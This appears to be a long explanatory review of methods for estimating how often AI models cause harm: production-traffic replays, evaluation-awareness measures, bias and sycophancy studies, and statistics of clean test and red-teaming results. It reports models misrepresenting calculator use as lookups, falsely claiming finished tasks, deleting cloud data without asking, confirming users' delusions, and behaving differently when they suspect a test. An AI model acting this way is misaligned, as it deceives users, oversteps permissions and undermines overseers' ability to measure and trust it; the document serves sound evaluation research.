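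The results also changed as the team corrected mistakes. It had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was. Before that correction, the replay beat this assumption on average, though not significantly (p = 0.20). The comparison with challenging prompts also weakened, from p = 0.006 to p = 0.047, when the researchers fixed an error in the challenging-prompts forecasts. They had already seen the outcomes by then, and they don't treat the final result as confirmation. The forecasts from before the release had given p = 0.13.

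Williams and colleagues point out that the replay beat the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed at least 1.5-fold, and in 3 of the other 9. This difference partly follows from how the categories were grouped, because a forecast of no change is wrong by at least 1.5-fold in the first group and by less than that in the second. A developer also cannot know before release which group a category will fall into.

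Readers of the shorter accounts could easily miss these results. In its summary, OpenAI compares the methods only where rates changed by at least 1.5-fold. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% and 54% figures but omits the comparison with unchanged rates and the 21-fold error.

### Calculator hacking

That miss involved calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had looked something up. The fault first appeared in GPT-5.1. When Williams and colleagues later audited replays of GPT-5.1 on older conversations, they found it, so the same audit would have revealed it before release. This is the best evidence that a replay can expose a new problem nobody had thought to test for. For GPT-5.4, however, the replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

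To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the conversations were the same as in real service, so any gap between the two rates had to come from the simulated conditions or from chance. They also compared these replays with GPT-5.4's replays of GPT-5.2's conversations to see how much the change in conversations mattered. The simulated conditions caused most of the largest errors, including this one. Had the simulation matched real conditions perfectly, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects that the main fault was software that generated replies differently from the live service, and says it has since fixed this.

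If so, the worst errors are an engineering problem rather than a flaw in the idea. But a developer can run this check on a new model only after release, once it has its own conversations. Before release, the closest substitute is to replay the old model's traffic through the old model, which could miss a problem that affects only the new one.

Changes in what people send mattered less than Williams and colleagues had expected, though they weren't negligible. Rates drifted from week to week while the same model was in service, and this drift was typically larger than the change from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed the standing instructions and other settings during those weeks, which may explain some of the drift. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would have been better.

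The audit found no new kind of misalignment in a sample of 700,000 replies from GPT-5.4's real traffic. The researchers conclude that any new kind occurred in fewer than 0.003% of replies, or about 20 in the sample. This assumes that the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times. The audit did catch calculator hacking, but that is weak evidence for the assumption because calculator hacking is fairly common.

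### What a replay leaves out

The simulation stops after one reply, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. If the new model would gradually draw a lonely user into dependence on it, or calm an angry one down, the replay will miss much of that. GPT-5.4 encouraged unhealthy emotional reliance in 32.1 of every 100,000 replies, three times the forecast of 10.6. The short replay may not be the cause of this error, since GPT-5.2's rate of 12.6 was nearly as far from GPT-5.4's rate as the forecast was, and Williams and colleagues got no meaningful improvement when they simulated more turns in preliminary experiments.

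Besides users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, the researchers excluded Temporary Chats, business accounts, OpenAI's own staff, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and the interface for outside developers. They applied the same filter when they checked the forecasts, so the reported accuracy applies only to the remaining traffic. That traffic may leave out some embarrassing or illegal questions, which people may well prefer to ask in a Temporary Chat.

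Faults can also be too rare to appear in a replay. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in a replay of a million. Testers could oversample risky conversations and correct for it afterwards, but that would not help with a fault that only a new tool makes possible, because the old conversations contain nothing that would trigger it.

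### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

Replays may have another advantage over written tests because they look like real use. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified each transcript as real use or a test. A monitor searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test. A second monitor searched for "metagaming", a broader category covering any reasoning about how someone might be grading or overseeing the model.

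Researchers compared real conversations with tests for scheming, tests for reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task properly), two sets of coding problems, a mathematics competition and a private set of questions.

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the transcript a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
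| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The detector labelled 5.1% of replays as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. On all three measures, replays were within a factor of 2.6 of real use. The clues in the traditional tests were mostly crude, such as exam-style wording or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations that the detector mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or doing their homework.

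If a model detects that it is being tested, it may behave well because it predicts that its output will be checked, which makes the measured harm rate too low. As OpenAI notes in the GPT-6 Astra card, a model may also be careless because it treats the situation as a toy problem in which nothing can go wrong. The measured rate is then too high.

For either to happen, the model has to recognise the test while it is working and act differently as a result. The detector's near-perfect score shows only that a copy of the model can find the clues when asked to look for them. Explicit mentions of the test in the model's own reasoning are more relevant evidence, but they were much less common. Monitors that read the reasoning judged that such thoughts influenced decisions more often in alignment tests than in replays, but this is an interpretation of what the model wrote. Running the same task with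 and without the clues and comparing the harm rates would provide better evidence.

None of the traditional tests in this experiment consisted of harmful requests or challenging prompts. OpenAI says that many of its own traditional tests come from production traffic and don't have this problem. Evaluation awareness is therefore unlikely to explain the challenging prompts' weaker forecasts. More plausible reasons are that the prompts were selected for difficulty and that perfect scores left no room for change.

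### Use in later system cards

OpenAI has continued to publish replay results but has not always checked them afterwards. In April 2026 it forecast that 56 of every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would break its harassment policy. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-5.6 card that by July it had changed its method too much to compare the April forecasts fairly with GPT-5.5's actual behavior. It forecast a harassment rate of 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the card shows no significant difference in harassment between the two models. Most of the apparent sixfold improvement must therefore come from the new method.

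The July card included the substitute check, in which the old model replays its own traffic. The median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misalignment. OpenAI also compared a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one, rather than with the old model's real rate. This is sensible because simulation errors that affect both models alike largely cancel. OpenAI counted a difference as significant if p was below 0.1, without correcting for the number of categories. At that threshold, 20 comparisons between two identical models would produce up to two false alarms on average.

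Coding agents are harder to replay because they edit files, run programs and send requests to other systems, so an untested model could do damage. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, past responses from the same tools, and read-only network access. They showed a judge model a real and a simulated ending and asked which was real. When the simulator had all this help, the judge chose the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6%. A perfect imitation would be chosen 50% of the time. In the two later cards, the figure was about 42%.

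OpenAI got a useful warning about GPT-5.6 Sol by having the model continue coding sessions of OpenAI staff. Compared with GPT-5.5, it more often misbehaved severely, which means taking actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use of the new model. Some of the replayed sessions came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the forecast slightly easier than one based only on the old model's traffic.

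OpenAI called the absolute rate, 0.251%, low. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* objected that this means about one task in 400. The objection is fair, because people may use the tool many times a day.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Sol's rate was 0.135%, about half its July figure, but the tasks were different and OpenAI had increased the kinds of misbehaviour it tracked from 6 to 11. The rates are therefore mainly useful for comparing models within the same replay.

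Astra's reasoning also showed more evaluation awareness during replays, in 9.6% of tasks compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Other models had produced those sessions, which may explain part of the difference. OpenAI gives more weight to the judge's 42.6%, and it found almost the same rate of metagaming in replays as in production. But the judge compared two endings, which is different from measuring whether the model starts to suspect it is being tested.

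When OpenAI dropped every task in which either model had voiced a suspicion that it was being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. Voiced suspicion therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, but Astra may have suspected a test without saying so. Transformer raised the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had in tests by Apollo Research, an outside safety group. Sol may have noticed less often, or noticed without writing it down. In Apollo's tests, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

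### A version for outsiders

Researchers outside a company can replay public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat. Their forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would do better, compared with 50% for guessing. This is better than one might expect from conversations two to three years old.

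Some forecasts were much further off than the average. Sheahan and Carroll extended the analysis to five models and found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Forecasts based on WildChat were worst for six faults involving agents and tools, including calculator hacking and false claims to have finished a task, with errors about 37 times larger than in the other categories. The exact figure means little, because such a ratio can become enormous when a sample contains almost no cases. But the weakness is easy to explain, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Even so, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking in the replays at about the real rate.

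Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning either. In the five-model analysis, hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because a grader who sees only a confident answer can't tell that the reasoning contained doubts.

The experiment still gave these imaginary outsiders some help. Sheahan and Carroll ran the models with the same safety systems as the live service, and they used private data to measure the errors. An outsider studying another company's model could not measure them this way. WildChat's users were also talking to early versions of ChatGPT, and Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether the collection predicts the behavior of other companies' models as well as it does that of OpenAI's. They encourage other developers to test this with their own traffic.

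### Why ordinary chats and Petri rank models alike

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare companies. They collected replies from 15 models by four developers to 10,000 of its prompts, then asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without giving it a list of faults to look for. They compared the results with published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models. Rather than randomly sampling real use, Petri generates long artificial conversations intended to draw out serious misbehaviour, such as deceiving people or undermining human oversight.

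Eleven models appeared in both sets of results, and the two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.973. Of the 55 pairs of models, 53 were in the same order in both rankings. Moving one model by two places would make the rankings match exactly.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement. A model's general tendency to behave well or badly may show in ordinary conversations and extend to dangerous situations, in which case a developer could learn something about rare and serious failures from a simple test on everyday chats. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as inventing facts or agreeing too readily to requests. The agreement would then show only that both methods measure everyday quality, and a good score on either would be weak evidence that a model avoids the serious failures Petri was built to find. Sheahan and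 Carroll call the second explanation more cautious but don't choose between the two.

The second possibility seems more likely, because common faults will usually dominate an average over many conversations. The two sets of scores may also agree simply because both follow a similar trend over time. Any two measures that improve steadily with each generation of models will rank those models in much the same order.

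The comparison has weaknesses. Some points on the published Petri chart had no labels, so Sheahan and Carroll used release dates to infer which models they represented. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge instead hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. A more informative check would score Petri's serious and everyday failures separately, then see which of the two rankings the WildChat ranking resembles among models released at about the same time.

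## Testing for harms that arise without provocation

GPT-5.1's calculator hacking turned up in everyday chats without provocation, and early models sometimes continued harmless half-sentences with abuse. A grader can see either fault in a single reply. Other unprovoked harms are harder to catch because each reply looks fine by itself.

A parent might ask for a bedtime story about a child who becomes an engineer and get one about a boy. That story is harmless by itself, so a grader who reads such stories one at a time will mark none of them as harmful. But if nine in ten engineers in the model's stories are boys and nine in ten nurses are girls, children who hear many of these stories may conclude that some jobs are not open to them.

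Agreeing with a sincere user can also do harm gradually. Someone who asks whether a colleague is plotting against him, and gets a sympathetic yes, may come back ten minutes later with more evidence. Each of his messages would fit in an ordinary conversation, and he isn't attacking the model.

### Trick tests and writing tasks

Many tests for bias use short puzzles that are civil in tone but designed mainly to bring out bias. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) call these contrived scenarios trick tests. They asked whether the model that does best on these tests is also the least biased at realistic writing tasks.

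The researchers looked only at gender and occupation, using 20 jobs held mostly by women and 20 held mostly by men. One puzzle gave the model sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and asked who "he" was. A biased model is more likely to answer correctly when the pronoun fits the stereotype. In the other puzzle, the model continued a fragment such as "accountant is", and the researchers compared how likely the next word was to be male or female. They scored this puzzle in two ways, so there were three trick tests in all.

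The realistic tasks were to write a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do the job, a persona (a product designer's sketch of an imaginary customer), and a short paragraph for someone learning English. Each model wrote 30 or 64 texts for each combination of job and task. The researchers counted pronouns to decide whether each text was about a man or a woman.

For each job, let m and f be the shares of male and female texts, and s and a the shares that fit and contradict the stereotype. The three measures are averages over the 40 jobs:

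stereotype = average of (s − a)

neutrality = average of |m − f|

skew = average of (m − f)

A model that made every character a woman would score 1 on neutrality, the worst possible result, and −1 on skew. Its stereotype score would be 0, because it would contradict the stereotype in half the jobs. A model that always followed the stereotype would score 1 on both stereotype and neutrality and 0 on skew. So which model ranks as least biased can depend on the measure, even on the same task.

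Lum and colleagues tested three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM. Among the Llama models, the one with 13 billion parameters looked least biased on all three trick tests. On the realistic tasks, it was least biased in only two of the nine combinations of task and measure. Someone who picked one of the three models at random would find the least biased one in three of the nine on average. The Flan-PaLM results were similar, and the researchers concluded that choosing a model by trick test was no better than chance.

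The evidence for that conclusion is limited. All nine combinations involve the same three Llama models, and all three measures use the same texts. Sampling noise could also change the order of models with similar scores. With 30 texts per job, even a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.14 on neutrality, for the same reason that 30 coin tosses seldom give exactly 15 heads. The results are a good reason not to choose a model for a particular task by trick test alone, but they can't rule out a modest relationship between the two kinds of test.

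Results also differed between the realistic tasks, which counts against replacing the trick tests with a single "typical" benchmark. A publisher of children's stories would have learned little from the results for the English exercises, although both tasks involve writing about someone with a particular job. Lum and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't base their wording on a systematic review of real prompts, and their results don't show how often people ask for such texts.

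### The same request under two names

A developer can measure bias in ordinary use by having a model answer the same real request under different user names. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. They use "first-person fairness" to mean fairness to the user, as opposed to the people a model might rank, such as job applicants. ChatGPT can remember a user's name between chats, and at the time it had access to a name in about 15% of chats.

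The researchers used only the first message of each chat, because a different first reply might have changed what the user wrote next. The model answered each message twice, once with a typically female name for the user and once with a typically male one. GPT-4o compared the two replies and assessed whether it would be a harmful stereotype to give the first to a woman and the second to a man, to do the reverse, or neither. It assessed each pair in both orders. The researchers hid which reply belonged to which name, because in earlier trials, when the grader could see the names, it labeled nearly any difference harmful, often even after the researchers swapped the names.

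One user had asked for projects for "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the model gives each kind of answer half the time whatever the name, a random pair still has a 25% chance of education for the woman and engineering for the man. It has the same chance of the reverse. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract one from the other:

net rate = P(pair fits the stereotype) − P(pair reverses it)

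Here the net rate is zero. If the woman got education projects 60% of the time and the man 40%, the two probabilities would be 36% and 16%, and the net rate would be 20%. Neither user could detect this difference from a single chat. The measure is also sensitive to wording. When the researchers changed "5" to "some" in the real request, the difference between the names disappeared.

On a random sample of English chats, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was highest for open-ended writing. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the study, exceeded 2% on requests to write a story, while the others stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant difference in reply quality by gender or race.

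The gender results deserve more trust than the race results. On 50 pairs of replies to public prompts, the grader's ratings of gender stereotypes correlated at 0.86 with the average human rating. For race, the correlation was 0.75 for comparisons of Asian and White names, 0.67 for Black and White names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and White names.

The method also misses any bias that depends on how people write or what they ask about, because it changes only the name. The rates were about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from a profile, although the tasks with high rates were much the same in both cases.

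This study supports Lum and colleagues' case against a single benchmark, because an average over all chats would have hidden the problem with stories. But its results were consistent across tasks when the difference between models was large. Eloundou and colleagues compared four models before and after reinforcement learning. Ratings of harmful gender stereotypes fell by a factor of roughly 3 to 12 on all 18 tasks they checked and on a random sample of chats. They had picked the tasks partly because they showed bias, which left plenty of room for improvement.

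Ranking models by their WildChat replies gives nearly the same order as ranking them by Petri audits. This may be another case in which the models differ so much that any test would rank them the same way. Two tests are less likely to produce the same order when the models are of similar quality, and developers choosing a model usually have to decide between similar ones.

OpenAI now runs the name test on its set of difficult prompts and divides the result by ten. In April 2026, it reported scores of 0.0128 for GPT-5.1, 0.0100 for GPT-5.2, 0.0088 for GPT-5.4 and 0.0112 for GPT-5.5, where lower is better. GPT-5.5's score was within the margin of error of the scores for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

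If these scores are proportions, they imply a bias of about 1% in ordinary use, roughly ten times the highest rate that Eloundou and colleagues allowed for on random chats in 2024. The newer models could be more biased, but the test is more likely to explain the difference. It uses requests such as "Write a fairytale", and the user gives a name at the start of the conversation. Dividing by ten probably doesn't correct for the difference between this test and ordinary use. The scores are still useful for comparing OpenAI's models with one another.

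### Mental-health conversations on ChatGPT

For some harms, the developer first needs to know how many users are at risk. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of distress and results for an October update to GPT-5. The table compares the updated model with the August version. The hard cases are more than 1,000 conversations per category that OpenAI chose because they were likely to draw bad replies. An automated grader scored the replies.

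| Concern | Weekly users | Messages | Good replies on hard cases, August | Good replies on hard cases, October | Fall in hard-case failures | Estimated fall in failures in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% | 97% | 94% | about 80% |

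The first two columns of percentages have different denominators, since one gives a share of weekly users and the other a share of messages. A person who shows signs of mania in one message out of a hundred counts as one user in the first measure, but only that one message counts in the second. The suicide figures also use different definitions. The figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages includes implicit signs. For every hundred million weekly users, 0.15% is 150,000 people.

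These percentages measure how often people bring such problems to ChatGPT, but calculating a harm rate also requires the chance of a bad reply. OpenAI published that chance for the hard cases, where it is far too high to represent ordinary use. For real traffic, it published only the relative decrease. For example, it reported that bad replies to people with signs of psychosis or mania became about 65% less common, but not how common they had been.

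For mental health and emotional reliance, the update looked better on the hard cases than in real traffic. For self-harm, the two estimates nearly match. The way the hard cases were selected probably explains much of the difference. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance as built around cases that existing models handled badly.

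Because the events are so rare, even a small detector error rate can distort the prevalence figures. Suppose one message in 10,000 shows signs of mania, and a detector finds all of these but also flags one in a thousand of the rest. It will flag about eleven messages in 10,000, and ten of them will be mistakes. OpenAI explains this problem but doesn't publish its detector's error rates with the estimates.

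Experts also disagree about what a good reply is. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. An automated score of 97% therefore can't mean that 97% of clinicians would approve of a given reply.

In OpenAI's later tests with simulated users, the share of acceptable replies on emotional reliance rose from 0.953 for GPT-5.2 to 0.985 for GPT-5.4, so failures fell by about two-thirds. In real ChatGPT traffic, however, Williams and colleagues found that replies encouraging unhealthy reliance were about two and a half times as common with GPT-5.4 as with GPT-5.2.

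Both results could be correct. More people may have come to GPT-5.4 for company, which would raise the real rate even if the model treated each of them better. The graders may also have applied different standards. But a developer who relied on the simulation alone would have expected the problem to shrink.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, measured interactions between user and model instead of counting only the users at risk. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Because transcripts seldom show what someone values, the researchers mainly graded the *potential* for each kind of harm, which arises when, for example, Claude confirms a delusion or a user hands over one personal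 decision after another.

Researchers sampled 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, removed conversations with almost no relevance, such as purely technical ones, and any in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe.

Anthropic reports severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in about 1 in 2,100 and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. These rates are for the whole sample, in which software development was the most common subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. A companion app built on Claude could therefore have a much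 higher rate than Claude.ai, even with the same model.

The grading is less certain than the size of the sample suggests. More than 95% of the grades were within one step of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-step scale. A grader that called every conversation mild would be more than one step out only on the severe ones. The first filter also removed about a tenth of the conversations that had moderate or severe signs of a problem. Sharma and colleagues say their figures are not high-precision estimates.

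The descriptions of the conversations show why single hostile prompts would miss these harms. In one group, users suspected that family members, colleagues or government agencies were persecuting them, and Claude confirmed their suspicions over about 30 to 50 exchanges or more. The users asked questions such as "am I crazy?" and treated each answer as further proof. In most groups of conversations with distorted beliefs, the distortion got worse as the conversations went on, whereas distorted value judgements usually stayed at about the same level.

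Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. OpenAI has described the same difficulty with self-harm and threats to others, where the signs may be spread over many messages.

User complaints are a poor way to find potentially harmful conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values or judgement, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave good ratings. A test set made from conversations that users disliked would leave out most of the potentially harmful ones.

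The researchers found signs that harm involving beliefs had occurred in 0.048% of conversations, and harm involving actions in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably too low, since many people never return to tell a chatbot that they regret its advice. But the grader may have mistaken some harmless conversations for harmful ones, which would inflate the figures.

### Friendlier models and false beliefs

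Prevalence studies can't show why a model agrees too readily. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, ran an experiment to test one possible cause, training a model to sound warm. They took 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer tone without changing their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version.

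The test questions covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average, with increases ranging from 4.9 points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages. When the user also stated a false belief, the gap grew to 11 points. *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked whether the moon landings were real. The original model said yes, while the warm one replied that there were many differing opinions.

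Warmth seems to be the cause. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, neutral style, the models' accuracy stayed about the same or improved.

On AdvBench, one of the sets of harmful requests that Kaur compared with real queries, the warm and original models refused at similar rates. A developer who checked only whether warmth had weakened refusals would therefore have missed the problem.

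The questions resemble real use in that they are civil and the model answers in its own words. The researchers also turned exam questions about a patient into questions about the user's brother or sister, but none of the questions came from users. To imitate emotion, the researchers wrote a few sentences expressing sadness, anger or closeness to the model and attached them to questions at random, so a person might mention his grief while asking a trivia question. In real conversations the sadness and the question are often about the same thing, and the effect on accuracy could be larger or smaller there.

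Ibrahim and colleagues warn that they may have overestimated the risk if people rarely combine factual questions with emotion and personal details. Much of the increase in errors would remain even then. Warm models' error rate was 7.43 points higher than the original models' on plain questions and 11.9 points higher when users expressed sadness. If 2% of an application's factual questions came with an expression of sadness and the rest were plain, the average gap would be 7.5 points, and nearly all the extra mistakes would reach people who had not mentioned their feelings.

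## Calculating what a result allows you to claim

A model answers 520 test prompts, and the grader marks none of the replies as harmful. The measured harm rate is zero, but a model that gives a harmful reply to one prompt in a thousand on average would get the same result 59% of the time. To decide what to claim, the tester has to calculate how high the true rate could be before zero harmful replies became implausible.

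### The rule of three

Suppose each of n prompts independently has a chance p of a harmful reply. The chance of no failures is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, a rate is implausible if it would produce a result this good less than 5% of the time, so the highest plausible rate solves:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and therefore:

p ≈ 3/n

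Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths in their series of operations. For 520 prompts, the exact upper bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. If the test produces failures, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 for one failure, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three, so one failure in 520 prompts gives an upper bound of about 0.9%.

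The bound holds only for the distribution that the prompts came from. Random requests to a homework tutor give a bound on the tutor's harm rate, but hostile prompts give a bound only for hostile prompts of that kind, which differ a good deal from ordinary queries.

Testers can reasonably assume that models help with building a weapon less often in ordinary use than under hostile prompts, because few people get such help by accident. That assumption is a bad one for calculator hacking or for agreeing with a user's false belief, since neither needs provocation.

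### How much a clean result should change a belief

Kaur measures the strength of a clean result with a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the result under one hypothesis divided by its chance under another. She compares a model that fails at a given rate with one that fails half as often. For 520 independent prompts, her formulas give:

| Higher rate | Chance of a clean result at that rate | Odds in favour of half that rate | Prompts needed to make a clean result less than 5% likely |
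|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 13.7 to 1 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 1.3 to 1 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 1.03 to 1 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 1.003 to 1 | 299,572 |

The odds apply to someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely. After a clean result, that person should put the chance of the 1% rate at about 7%. If the two rates were 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, the same result would lower the chance of the higher rate only from 50% to 49%.

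Many harms in real use are rare enough for this to matter. At the rate Williams and colleagues found for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, for example, a random sample of 520 replies would contain no cases 83% of the time.

What a single failure indicates also depends on the rates being compared. In 520 prompts, a model with a 1% harm rate should fail about five times, and one with a 0.5% rate two or three times, so exactly one failure favours the lower rate by nearly 7 to 1. If the rates are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, one failure favours the higher rate by almost 2 to 1. According to Kaur, a clean result from 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single failure when the rate is above about 0.13%, and weaker evidence when it is below that.

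The strength of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone who starts with even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs a likelihood ratio of 100 to 1. By Kaur's calculation, that requires 915 clean prompts if the feared rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. Even 100,000 clean prompts can't double the odds in favour of the lower rate if the feared rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

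### Near-duplicates and repeated tries

All these calculations assume that prompts are independent, but prompts in hostile benchmarks often aren't. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared every prompt in AdvBench with every other. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of the 520 prompts were nearly identical to at least one other. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique.

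The usual correction for such overlap divides the number of prompts by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

Here m is the number of prompts in each family of near-duplicates, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 52 families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 520 prompts give about as much information as 274 independent ones.

Putting 274 into the rule of three would give a bound of 1.1%. Kaur advises against this shortcut and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from family to family. That model gives 0.82% here. If every family passed or failed as a whole, the test would contain only 52 independent prompts, and the bound would be 5.6%. The tester can't tell from a clean result which of these figures is right, because ρ can't be estimated without failures. The tester has to estimate it from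 another model's failures on the same prompts or assume a cautious value.

*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, includes a check of this kind, which treats 38 of its 200 harm queries as redundant and leaves 162. Ordinary margins of error shrink with the square root of the sample size, so using all 200 queries would make them too narrow by a factor of 1.11. The rule of three, which gives an upper bound after a clean result, is inversely proportional to the sample size, so that bound would be too low by a factor of 1.23.

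A result based on several replies to each prompt needs the same kind of correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful output on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. The rate per prompt is 1.2%, with a 95% range of 0.33% to 3.09%, but users receive individual replies, and the card does not give the number of harmful replies. If one harmful reply was enough for a prompt to count, there were between 4 and 20 harmful replies, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2% per reply.

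Trying each prompt more times also raises the share of prompts that count as failures. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports tests of two small open models on 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark. With five tries per prompt, one model failed at least once on 13.5% of them and the other on 1.5%. In a separate run with 150 tries, the shares were 27.3% and 5.1%. None of these percentages means much without the number of tries.

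### What a failed attack is worth

Skilled attackers can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Let q₁ be the chance that an attack succeeds against an unsafe model and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against a safe one. If the attack fails, the odds in favour of the safe model are:

(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)

Kaur uses illustrative figures to show that a failed red-teaming campaign is stronger evidence of safety when the campaign is much more likely to break an unsafe model than a safe one. If it breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, it is 9 times as likely to fail against a safe model as against an unsafe one. She calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 prompts to provide equally strong evidence if the feared rate were 1 in 1,000. If the campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail against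 a safe model, and five such failures are weaker evidence than one failure of the first campaign. If it breaks 90% of both, its failure is no evidence of safety.

An attack's success rate alone therefore doesn't show how informative the attack is. To estimate q₁, the tester can run the same campaign against a model known to have the dangerous ability, such as one without its safeguards. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against them. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model that the tester already has good reason to call safe.

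The four outside firms' failure to find a severe jailbreak in GPT-6 Astra is evidence of this kind. If each firm had the 90% and 10% chances and worked independently, their four failures would give odds of about 6,600 to 1 in the model's favour. With chances of 90% and 85%, the odds would be about 5 to 1. OpenAI's description of the firms suggests that they are skilled, but skill at breaking models in general could raise both chances.

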